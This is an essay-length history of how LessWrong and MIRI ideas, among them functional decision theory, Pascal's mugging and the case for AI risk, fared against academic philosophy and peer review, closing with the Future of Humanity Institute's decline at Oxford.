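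Several readers thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood what a logic is for. If we assume that each face of a die has a one-in-six chance, we can use probability theory to work out that an even number has a chance of one half, but we can't use it to establish the assumption. Modal logic constrains claims about possibility in the same way, and engineers use it to verify hardware and software. Yudkowsky's model of a good reduction was the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation. But Pearl drew on the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who had used possible worlds to explain claims about what would have happened if things had been different.

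Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong writer who became head of MIRI at the end of 2011, knew the academic literature better than most users of the site. In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011), he argued that the site's usual positions had been standard for half a century in a movement that goes back to the Harvard philosopher W.V. Quine, who thought philosophy was continuous with science and wanted to study knowledge as a branch of psychology. Yudkowsky had written that he knew of no repository of the kind of philosophy he needed, and Muehlhauser answered that hundreds of philosophers were doing it. He conceded that they were a minority and that most of their colleagues still tested definitions against their intuitions about imagined cases.

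Yudkowsky replied that he had invented his positions when he needed them for his theory of friendly AI, and had looked for the closest academic equivalents afterwards. He thought some ideas took less work to reinvent than to look up and modify. Muehlhauser then posted a list of about twenty useful contributions from philosophy. Yudkowsky credited Alfred Tarski's work on truth to mathematics and Pearl's to AI research, and treated Bostrom as a transhumanist (someone who wants to enhance human beings with technology) who happened to work in philosophy. Another user complained that he was labelling whatever he disliked "philosophy". That seems fair, since any field will look unproductive if its successes are credited to other fields. But Yudkowsky had also asked for an example of a philosopher breaking a particular confusion down into mental steps, and general findings about unreliable intuitions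 didn't provide one.

Muehlhauser agreed with him more than this exchange suggests. Eight days after defending philosophy, Muehlhauser published *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (Muehlhauser, 2011), in which he estimated that 95% of philosophy was of no use to him. He thought journals favoured established topics, so a paper on a standard puzzle about knowledge had a better chance of publication than one on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. He was also unhappy with LessWrong, because Yudkowsky's best work was scattered across hundreds of posts and some very long papers and used its own vocabulary. Muehlhauser wanted it in short articles with standard terms and proper citations.

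*Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant* (Muehlhauser, December 2012) proposed teaching philosophy students probability, logic, computer science and the psychology of reasoning before they tackled the big questions. A commenter with a philosophy degree answered that reading the old philosophers trains the mind even where their ideas are wrong. Another thought Muehlhauser's grasp of philosophy was barely at undergraduate level and doubted that he could reform it. Muehlhauser said he did not expect to change universities quickly enough to matter. He was writing for amateurs, and for mathematicians and programmers who might work on friendly AI. Such training could supply MIRI with people who shared its methods, but they would have little practice in writing papers that a philosophy journal would accept.

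### Why academics leave questions open

A philosopher can admit to compiling positions and deny that this is a failure, because on many hard questions every known answer has a drawback. For example, someone who says zombies are impossible avoids treating consciousness as an extra ingredient added to the physical world, but has to explain why the description of a zombie seems to make sense. Someone who says they are possible can accept that intuition, but has trouble explaining how consciousness affects what anyone does or says. Declaring the question closed means accepting one of these drawbacks, and a newcomer who sees only the chosen answer may not learn that it has one.

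Publishing reinforces the habit. An author who relies on a disputed premise gives referees an easy reason to object, so arguing without one is safer. This limits what the author can conclude, but people who disagree about the premise can still use the result. Some philosophers also dismissed the rationalists as readily as the rationalists dismissed them. Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, called ideas about the Singularity, a future runaway growth of machine intelligence, borderline pseudoscience, and admitted he had a hard time taking many of the site's other positions seriously.

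A more sympathetic philosopher commented on Muehlhauser's 2011 posts under the username djc. Other users took this to be David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of mind and a defender of the possibility of zombies. He thought philosophy sometimes advances when a group works in relative isolation, developing the consequences of its assumptions without arguing about them. The group usually makes mistakes and reinvents things, but it also comes up with new ideas. This is a good defence of LessWrong's practice, provided that the group remembers which of its beliefs are assumptions and eventually explains its results to outsiders. LessWrong had explained its work on decision theory badly. He had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on it to five of the world's leading decision theorists, and those who replied had not grasped the main idea.

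### Newcomb's problem

The dispute over decision theory is the best-documented clash between the two ways of working. It starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if it predicts that a player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. After the predictor has gone, the player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

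| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, people should choose an action based on what it will cause. The player should therefore take both boxes, since nothing they do now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both pays $1,000 more in either column.

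Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. People who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The evidential theory does worse in another standard case. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes. On the usual reading, the evidential theory implies that people who would enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the gene. The causal theory implies that they should smoke, because abstaining wouldn't change whether they have it. Each theory has a case where its advice seems wrong, which is much of why the problem stayed open.

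The two communities answered Newcomb's problem very differently. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 21% towards taking one. The other 47% gave answers such as not knowing the problem well enough. Of the 31 specialists in decision theory, 61% favoured two boxes and 26% one. In the 2020 survey, which had a wider sample, 39% of all respondents favoured two boxes and 31% one. In LessWrong's 2012 survey of nearly 1,200 users, 61% chose one box and 7% chose two. Among respondents who picked a side, 90% on LessWrong favoured one box, compared with 40% of the philosophers in 2009 and 44% in 2020.

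There was a similar gap in ethics. About six in ten LessWrong users favoured consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong, compared with 24% of the philosophers in 2009. PhilPapers invited named academics, about half of whom replied in 2009, whereas anyone who visited LessWrong could take its survey. The surveys also worded the options differently, and in 2020 philosophers could endorse more than one answer. These differences probably can't explain a gap as wide as the one on Newcomb's problem. But the 90% support for one-boxing among LessWrong users is weak evidence that it is correct, because many of them had learned of the problem from an essay in which Yudkowsky argued for one-boxing.

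On other questions the rationalists were closer to the academic majority than their complaints suggested. In 2009, 59% of the philosophers thought free will was compatible with determinism, which is roughly Yudkowsky's view. On zombies, 23% thought they were possible, 36% thought they were conceivable but not possible, and 16% thought they were inconceivable. Most philosophers who took a side therefore agreed with Yudkowsky in rejecting zombies, but far fewer shared his certainty that the question was settled.

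### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out a theory meant to get both standard cases right. Nate Soares was by then the head of MIRI. All three theories score an action *A* in the same general way, adding up the value of the outcomes across the possible states of the world *S*, each weighted by a probability:

score of *A* = Σ P(*S*, given *A*) × value(*A*, *S*)

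The phrase "given *A*" means something different in evidential, causal and functional decision theory. In the evidential theory it means "if I learned that I was going to do *A*", and in the causal theory it means "if I were to do *A*". In the functional theory, a decision is the output of a mathematical procedure that may run in several places at once, and the phrase means "if the procedure I am using were to output *A*".

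The predictor in Newcomb's problem must have worked through the player's decision procedure, or something like it, to predict the choice. If the procedure outputs "one box", it also did so in the predictor's calculation, so the million is in the box. The gene for cancer does not run anyone's decision procedure, so the theory permits smoking.

The theory also differs from both of its rivals in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She is very good at reading people. Under both older theories, he should keep the money once he is safe in town, because paying then gains him nothing. The driver foresees that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert. If he follows the functional theory, she predicts that he will pay and takes him to town.

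### The referee's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the paper had already gone through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) because the paper's writers were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining ground among philosophers.

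One of Schwarz's examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. Under functional decision theory, the player should still take one. Someone blackmailed for a single payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret should also refuse, because people known to refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the person in the example is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He adds that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

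Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument was that people who follow their theory, functional decision theory, end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people are compared. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes do better. Among everyone who plays, those disposed to take one box do far better, because they are the ones who see full boxes. Both sides can agree on every figure and still disagree about which comparison determines what is rational. Even over a whole lifetime, who ends up richer depends on the environment. If someone set out to punish followers of the theory, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows it.

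In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the functional theory. If the theory advised against children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So the theory tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of the causal theory in the same position. A commenter on the LessWrong reply *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepted this conclusion and counted having children as the winning choice. That is consistent, because families that decide otherwise mostly have no descendants to face the problem. But the commenter's answer again compares outcomes across everyone who might have existed, and so doesn't address Schwarz's objection that the theory gives bad advice to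 a man who already exists.

Schwarz also thinks we can get most of the practical benefits without a new theory. Suppose two identical prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish follower of the causal theory confesses. But if each prisoner cares about the other's sentence as much as their own, silence is never worse than confessing, and it is much better if the other is silent too. Similarly, a person with enough pride will refuse to give in to a blackmailer. Schwarz would build an agent that follows the causal theory and cares about other people.

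He opposed publication for other reasons. He says he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads, and asks instead that they make a significant point clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments. He granted only that the point was significant. His most serious complaint concerned the phrase "if the procedure were to output *A*". The procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so if it actually outputs something else, the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic anything follows from such a falsehood, including that the opaque box is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had openly flagged this as their main open problem, but without a solution it is unclear exactly what the theory recommends.

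He also thought they had neglected earlier arguments. Academic philosophers had already explored similar ideas. A later post by Schwarz cites Christopher Meacham's 2010 paper on binding oneself in advance and Wolfgang Spohn's 2011 argument that causal decision theorists should take one box.

### MacAskill and the bomb

MacAskill took up functional decision theory after Carl Shulman suggested a low-effort way to find out why the rationalists and academic decision theorists disagreed. He posted the result, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), on LessWrong and apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper.

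MacAskill's best-known example offers a person two open boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb that will burn the person to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The person is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor. The functional theory recommends the left box, because if the person's decision procedure had output "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have planted the bomb. MacAskill thinks that when people know exactly what each option will bring, any acceptable theory must recommend the better one, and losing $100 is better than burning to death.

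Defenders reply that someone disposed to go left almost never sees a bomb. Before the prediction, that disposition carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of a horrible death, while the disposition to go right costs $100 for certain. At that stage, paying the $100 makes sense only for someone who would give more than $10²⁶ to avoid the death. This is a good argument about which disposition to have, but MacAskill asks what a person should do while looking at the bomb. The reply answers that question only for people who already think the best disposition determines which act is rational.

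MacAskill's next objection, which does not rely on intuitions about bombs, is that a predictor need not run the player's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor might only ask where people come from. On the natural reading, the link between choice and prediction is then merely statistical, so functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes, although recommending one box was supposed to be its great attraction. The MIRI researcher Abram Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thought it removed much of the motivation for the theory, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes the prediction.

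He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it wherever the ordinary one shows it. If the minus sign marks negative numbers in both places, the foreign machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign. If the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, their machine does exactly what the ordinary calculator does. The physical machine is the same on both interpretations. A defender needs an account of computation that rules one of them out, and MacAskill notes that on most existing accounts a single physical process can run many procedures at once.

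### What got through peer review

Soares had meanwhile been working with Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. The title comes from an older puzzle. A man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where he will be. Under the causal theory, as soon as the man expects to flee he has reason to stay, and vice versa. The functional theory ends this back-and-forth. Death will almost certainly be waiting in whichever city he chooses, so he might as well stay and avoid the journey.

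The paper begins with known counterexamples to both leading theories, adds new ones, and offers the functional theory as a way to handle them all. A reader trained in the field can tell from the first page which debate it belongs to, and this is much of what Schwarz had found lacking in the earlier manuscript. Both papers have the same central idea, including the dependence between different runs of one procedure. The later paper's acceptance shows that specialists considered the idea worth discussing, but not that they believed it, since Schwarz says referees often pass arguments that don't convince them.

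Levinstein has also said that rationalists tend to misdescribe defenders of the causal theory, who in his view are also trying to win but disagree about which cases to compare. Later arguments have stayed close to this disagreement. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blogger's critique, repeats the charges that functional decision theory is underspecified and gives absurd advice. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that many accomplished philosophers now work in AI companies and independent research organisations, and that a good share of them accept some form of the theory.

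### Why MIRI cared

MIRI's 2014 research agenda listed decision theory among its main topics. People rarely face accurate predictors outside philosophers' thought experiments, but a computer program can be copied, and another program can read its code or run it in advance. An advanced AI might therefore face situations like Newcomb's problem regularly. An AI that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself would have a reason to stop following it, since it would expect to do better against future predictors after the change. Designers who hope to predict a system's behavior would want to know how it would change itself.

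The difficulty of supposing falsehoods also arises in programming. A program might choose between a $5 note and a $10 note by proving statements about its own behaviour. If it proves that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true in ordinary logic, because the "if" part is false. The program may then take the $5 because of that statement. MIRI's researchers worked on such cases because they thought nobody could vouch for a powerful system's reasoning without understanding what good reasoning was. A funder later asked outside reviewers the separate question of whether these were the right problems to spend money on.

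The argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on functional decision theory, because someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can still accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The theory mattered more for deciding what to research. If MIRI was right that philosophers would leave the question open for decades and that AI builders would need an answer sooner, it made sense to pick the most promising answer and develop it. But a group that does this still has to keep considering the objections, and several of the most useful ones came from people outside it.

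### The dispute of 2023

In 2023 a philosophy undergraduate accused Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum of being frequently and egregiously wrong, citing his views on zombies, functional decision theory and animal consciousness. On zombies, the student said that Yudkowsky had misreported his opponents. Yudkowsky had written that the standard name for their position was epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects. Chalmers and the usual reference works say that a believer in zombies need not hold this view. Consciousness might affect the body in the actual world, while some other law produces the same physical effects in the zombies' world.

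Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to describe what the thought experiment implies, regardless of what philosophers say about it. A zombie has all the physical causes of human speech, so whatever it lacks can't be one of the reasons people talk about consciousness. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't excuse misnaming the position. He also objected that the post opened with personal attacks before supporting any of them.

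A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness partly defended Yudkowsky, while calling his confidence about AI doom crazy. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had made a mistake about zombies but thought it was a subtle one, since many philosophers do argue from zombies to epiphenomenalism by adding further premises. Yudkowsky's doubt that most animals are conscious was an extreme minority view, but some experts had held it. Peter Carruthers used to argue that animals lack consciousness because they cannot think about their own thoughts, though he later changed his mind. On decision theory, the commenter was impressed that a referee as qualified as Schwarz had considered the paper publishable after revision, since the best journals reject more than 95% of submissions and the paper's lead author had no formal training in philosophy.

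## Moving an argument from a blog to a journal or a book

Functional decision theory reached a leading journal only after an academic philosopher helped present it. Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, went from blog to journal in under two years because Bostrom rewrote it himself. The argument about AI risk took longer and changed more in the process.

### A mugger with a very large number

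Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. One common reply is that other gods are possible, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky thought the same problem could arise with finite numbers, because nothing guarantees that they cancel out.

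In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a post on Overcoming Bias, a stranger demands five dollars. If he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = a tower of powers of 3 that is 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall

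The mugger's number has one more arrow and is vastly larger again, yet it takes only six characters to write, which makes the threat hard to dismiss. Solomonoff induction gives a hypothesis a prior of about 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. If the mugger's story needs a program a million bits long, its prior is about one in 10 to the power of 301,030. But even 3↑↑4, which is negligible beside the mugger's number, has about 3.6 trillion digits, so the expected number of deaths is still unimaginably large. A slightly longer program can specify a far larger number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

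Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars. A person would laugh at the mugger, but he worried that an AI would act on its calculation and might neglect the whole Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. He considered lowering the prior of any hypothesis that takes a lot of computing, but that would also count against the existence of distant galaxies, since lights painted on a backdrop would take less computing. He had no solution, and invited any analytic philosophers who read the blog to find one.

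Some commenters thought that refusing might save people as easily as kill them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with a number this large even a slight imbalance matters. Hanson had a more promising idea, which the encyclopaedia entry *Pascal's mugging* traces to his comment of 21 October 2007. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, so the prior probability that someone is in that position should fall in proportion to *N*. If that probability is *p*/*N*, the expected number of deaths is *N* × *p*/*N*, or just *p*, whatever number the mugger names. Yudkowsky later objected that no realistic amount of evidence could convince someone who accepted this "leverage penalty", even if the mugger performed miracles in front of them.

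### The version in *Analysis*

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a comic dialogue for the philosophy journal *Analysis*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal back much more tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet now. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, and he refuses.

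The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man will keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected gain in days is:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

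| | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Bostrom, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 1,100 words | About 1,000 words, on three pages |
| Form and tone | A worried first-person essay | A joke told with a straight face |
| What the mugger does | Threatens to kill | Offers a reward |
| Why the probability stays high enough | Short programs can specify enormous numbers | Pascal commits himself to a figure before he hears the offer |
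| Sources | No academic works; thanks to three friends | One footnote, to Yudkowsky's post |
| Place of AI | The main worry | None |
| Ending | He refuses to pay and asks for help | Pascal pays, without comment from Bostrom |

Bostrom replaced the threat with an offer, which made the puzzle harder to escape. A 2010 LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, points out that people can deal with the threat by committing in advance to ignore blackmail. That policy does not cover a trade that would benefit both sides. Bostrom also had Pascal state that he maximises expected utility and that his utility has no upper limit, so a philosopher can see at once which assumption to question. If Pascal thought no outcome could be worth more than a million happy days, for example, the mugger's offer would be worth a ten-billionth of a day to him.

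Bostrom's paper leaves out Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that the probability falls more slowly than the reward grows. Bostrom's Pascal gives the same probability to any promise, however extravagant, though he has just sensibly given a larger promise a lower chance. A reader of the paper alone might conclude that Pascal's mistake was to answer the mugger's question. In his post, Yudkowsky argues that a careful reasoner would be caught too. Bostrom's footnote credits him with naming the problem and adds that various people had discussed related scenarios informally, which seems a little ungenerous.

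Academic writers could now build on a published text. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a paper in the journal *Utilitas*, borrows Bostrom's dialogue form. In it, a mugger tries to get a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint by appealing to the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's long-term future. Sandberg also thinks the argument bears on whether it is rational to study exotic risks. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison between the mugging and his own work, because he had meant the mugging to illustrate a fallacy. He thought nobody should defend work on AI by multiplying a tiny probability by a vast benefit, since some ways of reducing the danger had at least a moderate chance of succeeding.

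### A chapter with nothing to cite

The AI argument entered academic print by invitation. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, and Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters. One covered psychological research on biases, and the other covered AI. The editors already thought AI was worth discussing, so Yudkowsky did not have to persuade a journal's referees that it was.

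In an August 2006 draft of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) says that biases were far easier to write about, because they were settled science and he could quote the literature. On catastrophic risks from AI, he had found "no existing major works to cite". He relied instead on analogies from biology and engineering, and on examples of how people go wrong when they imagine minds unlike their own.

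One of Yudkowsky's examples of anthropomorphism is the cover of an old science-fiction magazine, on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect would presumably have no interest in her. An illustrator might answer that an advanced alien could re-engineer itself to like soft skin, but Yudkowsky replies that an alien that likes hard exoskeletons has no reason to want the change. He also describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly said that God could be in several places at once but retold stories as if God could be in only one. Other subjects made the same kind of mistake, to a lesser degree, with a fictional supercomputer called Uncomp. The experiment is good evidence that people unconsciously picture an AI as a person, but it doesn't show what an AI would want, so Yudkowsky had to argue for that separately.

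Some earlier writers had raised the danger. Muehlhauser (2012) lists Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1959 described machines designing ever better machines. But these were brief speculations, so Yudkowsky's remark about the literature was fair if by "major" he meant a sustained study.

Outsiders also criticised the chapter before it appeared. Yudkowsky circulated drafts of both chapters in a message that called the one on AI the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI". The AI chapter used a 2001 article by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard saw reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates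 a system's motives from its means of achieving them, and he said Yudkowsky made the same separation. His public reply raised the kind of objection an expert referee might have made.

### Chalmers and the academic neglect of the subject

David Chalmers became interested in writing about the singularity after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute organised. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) observed that one would expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to take a great interest in machines that might surpass humans, but that most had not. Good's ideas had drawn little response, and later discussion had taken place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops. Chalmers thought the idea's speculative flavour might have put academics off, and he called their resistance a shame. He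 named a few exceptions, including Bostrom and Hanson.

He acknowledged that others had discussed his main themes many times, especially outside universities. What he wanted to add was a careful analysis that would bring those themes to academics' attention. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

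1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people or machines from using their abilities. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false, and can then see what denying it would involve. Yudkowsky's chapter is livelier, but it makes disagreements harder to locate.

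Chalmers also separated growth in machine speed from growth in machine intelligence, which enthusiasts often treated as the same thing. In a 1996 web article, Yudkowsky had imagined AI researchers who need two years of work to double computing speed. Running on the faster machines, they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four years, after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He points out that machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or more intelligent without a speed explosion, and that physical limits would stop either process short of infinity.

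The rewriting made the claim less urgent. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Yudkowsky had predicted in the 1996 article that a singularity would occur by 2021, although he later marked the page obsolete. Chalmers thought human-level AI before 2100 somewhat more likely than not, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. A premise that allows centuries is easier to defend but gives readers less reason to change their plans. Chalmers also devoted part of the paper to whether a person could survive being "uploaded" to a computer, a subject closer to his expertise than the control of machines.

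The paper did get academics to respond. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* organised a symposium on it, and Chalmers (2012) thanked the commentators for their 26 contributions in his reply, *The singularity*.

### *Superintelligence* and its sources

Bostrom had written about the subject before the blogs existed. Sandberg mentions a 1997 paper in which Bostrom estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. In "The Superintelligent Will," published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, Bostrom named the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Yudkowsky had argued that people should not expect an AI to share human desires because possible minds vary enormously, and Bostrom turned this argument into a claim that philosophers could attack and defend.

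Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This answers the objection that a truly intelligent being would recognise what is good and pursue it, because a system could have that skill without caring about the good. For the second thesis, he credited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain "basic drives". Bostrom's list of means includes keeping one's present goals, which is why Yudkowsky's alien would not re-engineer itself to like soft skin.

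The book *Superintelligence* began in 2009 as one chapter of a planned work on existential risk. Sandberg recalls that the chapter got out of hand and became its own research project. A study group at the Oxford institute discussed the work as Bostrom wrote it, and people at a conference in January 2011 received an early manuscript. Oxford University Press published the book in 2014. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, notes that it roughly follows its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, beginning with how people might arrive at superintelligence.

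Bostrom took the intelligence explosion from Good and several other important ideas from Yudkowsky. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, although in Yudkowsky's draft both fit into a small dot on the range from an amoeba to a human. He also discusses "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal, posted on the Singularity Institute's website in 2004, that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. Bostrom names Yudkowsky in the text and cites him in the notes, but a reader who meets the argument only through the names of Bostrom's two theses could easily think that all of it came from Oxford.

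The tone also changed. Bostrom warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and he often describes dangers as things that could happen under certain conditions. Yudkowsky also warns in his chapter against believing too early that one understands AI, but he aims this warning mainly at people who expect a friendly machine.

A university press typically sends a proposal or manuscript to a few outside readers, who advise it on whether to publish and what to change. At Oxford, a committee of academics called the Delegates also has to approve the book. The outside readers judge the work as a whole and can catch serious mistakes, but few would be qualified to check every step of an argument that runs from brain science to international politics. Bostrom probably got closer criticism from his study group and the conference audience, many of whom already shared his concern.

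*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, but people who built AI still had doubts. According to Sandberg, the institute's researchers began publishing regularly at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone have since written the subject's history in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

### Oxford philosophers on the blogs

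Academics also used the blogs to try out ideas that were not ready for a journal. In *Moral uncertainty*, posted on 1 January 2009, Bostrom (2009) asked what people should do if they don't know which moral theory is true. Suppose someone is torn between a theory that values total happiness and one that values average happiness, and an action would add five units to the total but lower the average by two. Knowing how likely each theory is does not settle what to do, because five units on one scale need not be comparable with two on the other. Bostrom said the best general answer he and Ord had was a metaphor, though they also had arguments against several solutions and some tricks for special cases.

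Bostrom's parliament of moral theories gives each theory seats in proportion to its probability. Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide each issue, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even the delegates of a theory with few seats then have something to bargain with, and can give way on most issues in exchange for support on the few they care about most. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so nobody has to act at random.

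In Bostrom's example, someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism might donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom ended the post by asking readers for better ideas, and it drew 71 comments. LessWrong users later tried to make the model precise in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, which borrowed a method that mathematicians use to solve problems together online.

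For years, people who wanted to use the parliamentary model of moral uncertainty had little to cite except Bostrom's blog post. In 2023 the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published a paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt that applied bargaining theory to the same problem. Readers of the blog had the idea fourteen years earlier, but they had to guess how the delegates would bargain, and different guesses can lead to different decisions.

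### MIRI's changing policy

Bostrom could move freely between blogs and journals, but MIRI had to decide whether journals were worth the effort. In 2011, before he ran the organisation, Muehlhauser argued on LessWrong that it should publish in mainstream journals. He thought this would make academics take its work seriously and help it attract able researchers. The main objection was the time it would take to learn a discipline's literature and style and then wait for referees, because Yudkowsky's small group believed it was working against a deadline.

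Under Muehlhauser, MIRI produced more papers in a conventional format. But in November 2018 Soares, then its head, announced that it would keep most new results private unless there was a specific reason to release them. He worried that ideas for controlling powerful AI might also help others build it sooner, and he thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to keep asking whether an idea was safe to share. Both are real considerations, and the usual rewards of journal publishing give an author no reason to weigh the risk of speeding up AI. The policy meant that neither commenters nor referees could find mistakes in the unpublished work. Two years later MIRI reported that the research had largely failed, and outsiders had little material for judging why.

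### Two Oxford institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute wanted a university's standing without all of its habits. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom compared Oxford to "the big creaky wheel" but praised the hiding places that its inefficiency left for odd projects. That year the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. According to Sandberg, much of the money remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring altogether.

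Sandberg describes the institute's last years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One of the institute's administrators invented a joke unit, the Oxford, equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg adds that the institute could rarely appoint senior people from other disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic background. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Other researchers left during the hiring freeze, and in late 2023 the faculty said it would not renew the remaining contracts.

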